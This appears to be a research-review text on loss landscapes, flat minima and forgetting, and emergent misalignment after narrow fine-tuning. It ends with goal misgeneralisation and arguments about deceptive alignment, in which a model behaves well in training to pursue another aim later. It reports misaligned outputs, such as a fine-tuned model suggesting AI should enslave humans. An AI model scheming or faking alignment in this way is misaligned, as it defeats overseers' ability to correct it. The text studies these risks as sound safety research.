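Several functions often fit the training data equally well and so have the same loss, which researchers call underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) and other groups showed that models trained on the same task can perform very differently on new kinds of data, as Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) recount in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*.

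A two-weight version of the X-ray example shows how chance and training settings determine which function the network learns. Let x₁ measure visible signs of disease and x₂ the marker in the corner, which is easier to detect and so has larger values. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the hospital's archive, every sick patient has inputs (1, 10) and correct output 1, and every healthy patient has inputs (0, 0) and correct output 0. The loss is zero wherever w₁ + 10w₂ = 1.

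Starting from zero, gradient descent moves w₂ ten times as fast as w₁ and stops near (0.01, 0.099), where the marker supplies 99% of the output. The simplified Adam that uses only the gradient's sign moves both weights equally fast, so the marker supplies 91%. If gradient descent starts at (0.5, 0) instead, the marker supplies about half. All three networks have zero loss, but for a sick patient at a hospital that uses no markers, they output about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.5.

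### Classifiers in separate basins

A different random seed can change what a language network learns. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT. For each task, the classifiers differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

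In one task, the network had to predict whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A network that only checks for shared words predicts an implication in both cases. HANS is a diagnostic test made up of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail.

The researchers took the five classifiers that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst, and mixed their weights in pairs. On ordinary data, the loss stayed low between two good classifiers and between two bad ones, but there was usually a barrier between a good one and a bad one.

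They counted models as sharing a basin if averaging their weights, in any proportions, gives a loss at most slightly above the same weighted average of their losses. To group the models, they used the highest barrier on any segment of the line between each pair. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1. The ordinary barrier, measured over the whole line, is zero because no point has a higher loss than the ends, but the segment between the two dips has a barrier of 0.4.

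The models formed two clusters, and a model's position relative to them predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did. Models in both clusters relied on shortcuts. Those in the smaller cluster treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Those in the larger cluster took word order into account but tended to accept any grammatical unit of the first sentence as implied by it, as if "If it rains, the match ends" implied "The match ends". Classifiers trained to recognise paraphrased questions also formed clusters that matched their performance on a diagnostic test.

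Further training did not generally fix the shortcuts. Some paraphrase models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the better one, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it.

This is good evidence that basins can correspond to strategies. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers. However, the clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on ordinary data, so the models were similar but not equal by the usual measure.

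### Barriers and mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unchanged. For example, a network that recognises animals by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because a new background changes only the second network's loss.

Researchers trained some image networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position gave away the class, and others on pictures without the box. Moving the boxes at random substantially lowered the accuracy of the first group but not of the second. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but the straight lines between them crossed regions of higher loss, even after the researchers matched the networks' neurons.

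They conclude that if a barrier remains after accounting for the network's symmetries, the two models must use different mechanisms. But they corrected only for neuron order, arguing that other symmetries are unlikely to matter for solutions that SGD finds. A high barrier is also weak evidence that two models differ (see "Do separately trained networks arrive at the same solution?"), so the test with the moved boxes is more convincing.

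Networks with no barrier between them can also use different mechanisms. In the X-ray example, the zero-loss solutions form a straight line, so there is no barrier between a network that relies on the marker and one that relies on the disease.

Fine-tuning usually produces a model with no barrier between it and the original. Lubana and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on clean data may therefore leave the model relying on a misleading cue. For example, suppose a hospital fine-tunes the X-ray network from (0.01, 0.099) on images without markers. Since x₂ is always zero, the slope for w₂ is zero, so training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now detects the disease without a marker, but it still outputs 0.99 for a healthy patient whose image has one. To remove this reliance, the hospital needs images in which the marker suggests the wrong answer.

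Lubana and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method designed to move the weights to a solution on the far side of a barrier. On artificial data sets, it reduced reliance on misleading cues more than several recent alternatives.

### Equal pretraining loss

Language-model developers often use pretraining loss to compare models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, asked whether models with the same pretraining loss are equally useful for later tasks. They treated models as having the same loss if each came close to the lowest loss any model could reach, which they could calculate because they generated the text themselves. This minimum was 3.196 for text from a random grammar and 1.865 for text sampled from an existing language model.

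Researchers trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights to fill in missing words. Models with 41 million and 235 million weights kept improving on later classification tasks after their pretraining loss had levelled off. Larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The researchers also added a training objective designed to harm later performance, which it did without raising the pretraining loss.

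Two models with the same pretraining loss can behave differently on later tasks because those tasks use a model's internal representations as well as its predictions. A huge look-up table that gave the correct probability of every missing word would have the lowest possible pretraining loss. But a simple classifier did better with a trained network's representations than with the correct probabilities.

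In all three comparisons, the models with the lower sum of Hessian eigenvalues did better on later tasks. The researchers also proved that SGD tends toward such flat minima in this setting. Its noise persists even at the lowest loss, because the missing word remains uncertain. But real pretraining usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum, so the proof does not cover it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic training in *Nexus*. They count two models as having the "same loss" if their pretraining losses on held-out text differ by less than 0.01, though both losses could still fall. They compared AdamW with Nexus, their modified version of it, on models with about 3 billion weights. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

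| Learning-rate schedule | Method | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup-stable-decay | AdamW | 1.606 | 44% | 32% | 37.1% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | Nexus | 1.602 | 59% | 40% | 40.3% |
| Cosine | AdamW | 1.526 | 60% | 32% | 41.0% |
| Cosine | Nexus | 1.528 | 59% | 41% | 43.4% |

Nexus tries to make gradients from different parts of the data point in similar directions. It lets a temporary copy of the model take a small step on each of several mini-batches in turn, then gives the copy's total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. For two mini-batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂, the second gradient after a first step of size γ is approximately g₂ − γH₂g₁. Averaged over both orders, the extra term is

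−(γ/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = −(γ/2)∇(g₁·g₂)

Moving against the combined gradient therefore also increases the product g₁·g₂. Nexus gives all the small steps the same length, so it favours gradients that are similar in direction rather than large.

The idea is that similar gradients bring the minima for different data sources closer together, so the minimum for a new task is likely to be nearby. In a simple model, each source has a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, and the minima are scattered with variance σ². If a new task comes from the same distribution, its expected loss exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K, where K is the number of sources. With a = σ² = 1, the excess is 0.5 for two sources and 0.02 for 50, so the benefit of closer minima shrinks as the number of sources grows.

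The evidence for an effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The average loss on the benchmarks' own texts fell by about 0.03 under both schedules, far more than the difference in pretraining loss. But the 15-point gain on GSM8K disappeared with the cosine schedule. Individual scores were also noisy. When the researchers trained the AdamW model for twice as long, its score on GPQA, a science test, fell from 32.8% to 23.4% even though its pretraining loss improved.

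The minima hardly moved closer together either. The average distance to the minima for the pretraining sources fell from 1.452 to 1.441. For GSM8K, the distance fell by about 3%. Chen and colleagues expected the similarity between the GSM8K gradient and the pretraining gradient to rise, but it also fell.

The choice of optimiser does not always affect a model beyond changing its loss. Muon improved the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over AdamW, but it also lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029. When Chen and colleagues plotted benchmark loss against pretraining loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided.

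### Flatter models forget less

Models with equal loss can also respond differently to further training. Fine-tuning a language model on a new task often damages its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a vector Δ and the pretraining gradient is small, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ.

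In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining for flatness reduces this damage. They pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights using either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), then fine-tuned them on five data sets. In their main comparison, fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on computer code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after SAM, although both models reached the same loss on the code. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss, so the benefit was not just an effect of stopping earlier.

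A higher learning rate or a shorter decay at the end of pretraining had a similar benefit. For the 60-million-weight model, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, led to the least forgetting. Choosing the schedule by pretraining loss alone can therefore produce a worse model after fine-tuning.

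Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights that its developers had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual optimiser. The SAM model scored slightly lower on general benchmarks, at 42.9 compared with 43.2, but lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It also lost 40% less when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory. However, they report no improvement after fine-tuning on a music data set.

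The curvature measurements support this explanation. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature κ along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. But the quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially after long pretraining, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

### Learning-rate decay and overtraining

In 2025, Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can improve a model but make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect they called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) propose a cause in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. When the learning rate η falls during pretraining, the stability limit 2/η rises, which may allow the weights to enter sharper regions. Fine-tuning from a sharper region causes more forgetting.

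Researchers estimated sharpness by adding tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions shifted. In SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate decayed. Forgetting in SmolLM3 increased at the same point in training.

Rofin and colleagues tried to reproduce the rise in sharpness but failed. They trained a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 more steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the training was too short or that switching to different text disturbed it, and they acknowledge they cannot claim causation.

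The failed run tested only whether decay raises sharpness, not whether it increases forgetting. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the decay in controlled experiments. Their results are better evidence that decay affects forgetting, though they used far smaller models.

The learning rate used in fine-tuning can also affect how a model behaves at a given loss. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each to the same training loss, and the models trained with higher rates lost more of their general abilities. They attribute this to larger steps, which disturb the model's internal representations more for the same reduction in loss. Suppose a step of length α changes the representations in proportion to α and lowers the loss by α − ½α². A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095. A step of 1 changes the representations ten times as much but lowers the loss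 by only 0.5, about five times as much.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 6 million weights at different rates until all had a loss of 3.2 on English text, then fine-tuned them to equal loss on Spanish. Forgetting was lowest with a high rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning.

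But they argue that overtraining also has a simpler cause, which is that a small model runs out of storage capacity. They cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so 6 million weights hold at most about 3 megabytes. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but after training on 17,000 tokens per weight, the same model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

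These results relied on replay, in which the model generates text resembling its pretraining data and fine-tuning penalises changes to its predictions on that text. With enough spare capacity, replay nearly eliminated forgetting even at high fine-tuning rates. Forgetting can therefore be avoided even from a sharp starting point, presumably because replay steers the weights away from directions in which the pretraining loss rises steeply. Sharpness and limited capacity could both contribute to overtraining, since longer pretraining can increase sharpness and use up capacity.

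### Basins of ability and safety

Large models can keep their abilities when every weight changes slightly. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and collapsed beyond it. The researchers call the region where scores stay nearly constant a basin.

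These basins appear when the researchers count right and wrong answers, but the ordinary loss changes smoothly. If noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.7, the loss on it rises from 0.05 to 0.36, but the model may still give that answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold only partly explains the basins, because the wording of answers often changed within a basin while the final result stayed correct.

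The size of a basin depends on the model and the ability. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, but the coding basin was narrower. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight in Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged.

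Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen during pretraining. This and the finding that later checkpoints are sharper could both be true, because the measurements differ. Rofin and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 and recorded any shift in the predictions. A model's probabilities could become more sensitive to tiny changes while its answers become more robust to larger ones.

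### Random and directed changes

Resistance to random noise also gives a guarantee against deliberate changes, but a very weak one. Let s(w) be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, when noise with standard deviation σ is added to the weights w. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d to w′, then

s(w′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(w)) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The bound holds for every direction of movement, but only for the noisy version of the model.

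For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues estimate that s(w) is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 after a move of length 0.004. The random noise has a length of about 250, because it slightly changes each of roughly 7 billion weights. The guarantee therefore covers only moves tens of thousands of times shorter than the random changes the model can withstand.

The gap is so large because a random change spreads over all directions. A random change of length 250 typically moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one direction. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and is flat in all others. The random change then raises the loss by about 0.0045 on average, while a move of length 0.1 along the curved direction raises it by 5. When the researchers searched real models for the most damaging direction, even very short moves along it destroyed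 every ability they tested.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving the weights from Qwen2.5-7B towards a version its developers had fine-tuned for longer texts harmed safety about as little as moving them in a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, moved the weights in a more damaging direction. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction set by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. Harmful fine-tuning can also have much broader effects, known as emergent misalignment (see "Why can fine-tuning on narrow data change behaviour broadly?").

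## Why can fine-tuning on narrow data change behaviour broadly?

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the work, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. One answer suggested that AI should enslave humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Experts in a pre-registered survey did not predict the result.

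The training loss in this experiment depends only on answers to coding tasks. In principle, a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally could fit those tasks as well as a broadly harmful model, so something other than the data must favour the broadly harmful one.

### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

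Adding good advice from other domains to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With one part bad advice to twelve parts good, the model no longer gave misaligned answers to general questions, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded by penalising changes in behaviour elsewhere. They minimised

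loss on bad medical advice + β × divergence from the original model in other domains

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on good and bad advice about other subjects. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller β, some models also seemed misaligned only on medical advice, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change in their weights, because the penalty had only kept the broad change too small to affect their answers.

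The penalty's effect depends on the text used to compute it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the harmful training data. This curbed broad misalignment but also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour, because giving bad medical advice also departs from the original model.

### Efficiency and stability

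Soligo and colleagues trained general and narrow versions of three kinds of small add-on, each at a single layer. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + AB. AB had rank at most 1 in one case and at most 32 in the other.

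The researchers called a solution efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the weights. To measure this, they multiplied each trained add-on by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each length. The narrow solutions usually needed a greater length to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions' lowest loss.

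Stability is how well the loss withstands noise. The researchers replaced the trained numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. This is a relative of the flatness measures in "Do flat minima generalise better?", and raises the same worry about rescaling, since only the product AB matters. But a steering vector has no second factor to trade off against, and the result was the same there.

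When the penalty was removed from the narrow models and training continued on the medical data, both the steering vectors and the LoRA models shifted to the general solution.

A model with two adjustable numbers can reproduce these results. Let g be a change that affects every subject and n one that affects only medicine. The tendency to give bad advice is 3g + n on medical questions and 3g on all others, and the training loss is ln(1 + e^(−(3g + n))). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves g three times as fast as n. When the medical tendency reaches 3, the two solutions compare as follows:

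| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| (g, n) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0, 3) |
| Tendency on other subjects | 2.7 | 0 |
| Training loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Length | 0.95 | 3 |
| Average loss after noise with ε = 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.31 |

(The noise vector here has the same length as the solution vector.) If training continues from (0, 3) without a penalty, g again grows three times as fast as n. When the medical tendency has risen from 3 to 6, the tendency on other subjects has risen from 0 to 2.7.

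In this example, efficiency, stability and the return to the general solution all follow from the factor of 3. The three findings of Soligo and colleagues may likewise have a single cause, so they should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. The general solution's lower training loss is also weak evidence on its own, because only the narrow models were trained with a penalty. It is more informative that the narrow models moved to the general solution, rather than to a better narrow one, once the penalty was removed.

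### Available but disfavoured

The add-ons can represent the narrow solution, and it does the trained task about as well as the general one, but ordinary training moves away from it. Training went from the narrow solution to the general one when the researchers removed the penalty, and eventually from general to narrow when they added it, so no barrier between the two was high enough to block either change.

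A change that affects every subject may be so effective on medical questions because a narrow model needs an internal condition, "if the question is medical", and its loss is high when that condition fails. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow model that gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest has a higher average probability, 0.86, but also a higher loss, 0.33. This explanation is speculative, and language models recognise medical questions so easily that the condition should rarely fail.

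Soligo and colleagues look for an explanation in pretraining instead. The general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did when both had the same length. Pretraining may therefore have already created a strong internal direction for misaligned behaviour, which fine-tuning only has to amplify. In a talk with the same title, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had not run pretraining experiments to check this, that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding, and that they had not validated those measures for prediction.

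Other work on how models change during training partly fits this account. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented emergent misalignment by constraining certain internal features, but misalignment returned when training continued beyond the usual single pass through the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code learned an average of 93% of the coding behaviour before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance.

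The second result seems to suggest that the model learns the narrow solution first. But the broad change could also grow from the start and affect answers only once it is large enough. The models trained with a weak penalty show that this can happen. Scaling up the weight changes of an early checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Looking for other minima with learning-rate schedules

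Developers might not need a penalty if a different route through the landscape could lead to a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for such a route. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice. Some runs used a cosine schedule, with or without restarts, and warm-up periods of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate in one of three patterns.

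They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in score among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be high if one schedule had found a much better minimum.

| Questions | Number | Largest difference, alignment score | Largest difference, harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test for emergent misalignment | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
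| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harmful subjects | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Questions about harmful subjects | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The differences shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of the apparent gains were noise. Taking the largest of many differences makes this noise look bigger. In the largest test, lower training loss went with worse alignment (correlation 0.84). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all cause emergent misalignment.

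The experiment is decent evidence that, for this model and data set, these schedules do not lead to a much better-aligned solution at equal or lower loss, but it provides little evidence about whether such a solution exists. The training losses of the different schedules ended up close together, so the runs may have covered very little of the landscape. A schedule changes the size of the steps over time, but not which directions lower the loss fastest. In the two-number example, small steps of any size follow the same line from the start.

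The comparison could also have missed a narrow solution like the one Soligo and colleagues found. That solution had a higher training loss than the general one, and Zhang and colleagues counted an improvement only if the better-aligned run had the lower loss. The null result is therefore consistent with the idea that the narrow solution is disfavoured, but does not independently test that idea.

### Response length and data format

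In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust emergent misalignment and its reversal are. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the reverse sequence. Risky advice caused broad misalignment. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to undo it, and the model then stayed aligned even when training returned to risky advice.

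But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the LoRA weights turn sharply at the moment misalignment appears. In their runs, such turns occurred without a consistent relation to behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the format of the data also affects misalignment. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

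Li and colleagues also tested whether a single internal direction explains the effect. Soligo and colleagues had found very similar directions in models fine-tuned on different data sets, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues found a high similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice (0.77), but almost none between those for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

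The behaviour spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues compared the original model's internal signals for 822 test prompts with its average signal for the training prompts. The further a prompt's signal was from that average, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be (average rank correlation −0.73). The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. In the two-number example, the factor of 3 should vary from prompt to prompt and approach zero for prompts very different from the training data.

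### Judges, thresholds and lost ability

Most studies of emergent misalignment use another language model to score the fine-tuned model's answers, then count those below a threshold as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low misalignment rate is therefore not necessarily caused by harmful training data.

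Comparisons made with the same judge are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the threshold from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale and found that the direction of change from before to after an additional stage of training stayed the same in over 96% of runs.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a judge may mistake its confused answers for harmful ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that measures ability and coherence separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets each and excluded test questions that came from the same domain as the training data. They report each change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

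The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so part of its score may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 points but still changed by 0.306. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the test questions or fine-tuning alone probably didn't cause the effect.

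Scores on the usual eight-question test correlated strongly with the overall size of the change in behaviour (rank correlation 0.84) but did not show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions even though discrimination had increased by 0.18.

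### What survives of the geometric account

The efficiency and stability results use only the training loss, so they do not depend on a judge. Response length is also unlikely to explain them, since Soligo and colleagues trained both solutions on the same medical answers. The gap between 40% and 0% misaligned answers does depend on a judge, but it is much larger than the disagreements between judges that Gupta and colleagues found. For this model and data set, there is therefore fairly strong evidence that a narrow solution exists and that ordinary training tends to reach the broad one instead.

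Insecure code and bad medical advice can change a model in different directions, and the effect weakens with distance from the training data, so the idea that all harmful data sets share one general solution needs revising. "General" is better understood as "much broader than the training domain", and how much broader depends on the data's content and format.

It is less clear how far the preference for broad solutions extends beyond small add-ons at one layer. Qwen3.8-27B would be a useful test because it barely became misaligned on any data set. Domingues and colleagues suspect this is due to its unusual architecture, which meant their LoRA add-ons reached the attention weights of only 16 of its 64 layers. If the geometric account is right, a broad solution should have little or no efficiency advantage over a narrow one in that setup.

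## Can the landscape tell us which aims a model will acquire?

A model's aim is the result that its behaviour tends to bring about across different situations, including new ones. Two models with different aims can behave identically on every training example. They then sit at the same height on the training-loss landscape, so height alone cannot determine which of them training produces. One aim may still be more likely for other reasons, such as the route SGD takes or how much of weight space corresponds to each aim. Researchers have used both factors to estimate how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only as a means to some other end.

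### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels. After 200 million time steps, the agent was good at reaching it. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

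*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent picked up randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving right and seeking the coin earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made misgeneralisation much rarer. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55.5% of those randomised levels, it loses only about 0.09 points per level across all of training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more varied training. It had learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there,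 and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Colour and shape had been equally useful for earning reward during training, so the preference for colour came from the network and the training procedure.

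Such an agent may not have a single aim. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to assign high value to being at the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the reward estimates were highest just before the wall.

### Aims that training data cannot separate

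Varied levels help because an agent that ignores the coin then scores worse. They do not help if a model with the wrong aim understands what training rewards and does it anyway. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers models that perform perfectly in training, however varied the examples, and distinguishes three kinds:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' aim built in.
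- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that aim, such as "whatever these people want", and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the aim is.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term aim, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that aim later.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls deceptively aligned models schemers and lists what scheming requires. The model must understand that it is in training and have an aim that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes it to improve results. It must also expect that earning high reward now will give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve that aim. The CoinRun agent shows that training can produce a wrong aim, but there is no sign that the agent met any of these conditions.

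Hubinger considers two extremes of path dependence to estimate which kind of model would result from training. When path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things determines where it ends up, so similar runs can produce different models. When it is low, similar runs all reach essentially the same solution, which is the simplest by some measure.

### If the order of learning matters

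Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for what earns reward, such as "go right". It also learns about the world, and eventually about the training process. In Hubinger's account, the model then contains more information about what the developers want than its proxies do, and SGD can improve performance by connecting that information to the model's actions.

He compares three possible outcomes of training. To become internally aligned, the model would need perfect proxies before it understood the training process. He thinks this is unlikely for complicated aims, because each correction to a proxy improves performance less than the last. To become corrigibly aligned, it would need exactly the right pointer. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if it sees a person first. To become deceptively aligned, the model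 only has to turn an existing proxy into a long-term aim. For example, if it aims to collect coins forever and understands training, it has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

Evidence supports the general premise of path dependence. Hubinger cites copies of BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and Juneja and colleagues found the same with their text classifiers. But these results show only that runs can diverge. Hubinger defends the order of learning in his account mainly on grounds of plausibility, for example that developers use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than for fine-tuning.

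It is harder to argue that SGD could turn a short-term aim into a long-term one, because it would have to do so through tiny changes that each improve the reward. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but not a decisive one, because similar intuitions have misled people about whether eyes could evolve.

A simple formula shows when the objection is strong. Suppose the gain in reward is hsp, where h is how far the aim extends beyond the episode, s is how well the model understands training, and p is how well it plans, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If all three are 0.01, the slope for h is only 0.0001, so the landscape is almost flat, as it is near saddles that the weights can leave only if several groups of them move together. If s and p are already 1, the slope is 1, so h is much easier to increase if understanding and planning come first, as in Hubinger's account. But there may also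 be a threshold. If a slightly longer-term aim leads to exactly the same actions, the slope for h is zero and SGD gets no signal to extend the aim further. Both accounts are theoretical, and neither estimates this slope in a real network.

Hubinger also argues that a deceptively aligned model's aim stops changing, because any long-term aim would produce the same behaviour in training. The loss landscape would then be flat between those aims, but weight decay would still shrink the weights, an exception he acknowledges, and mini-batch noise can make them drift along a set of minima. Carlsmith adds that a model's aims may not be separable from its abilities, in which case updates that improve its performance could also change its aims.

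### If the simplest solution wins

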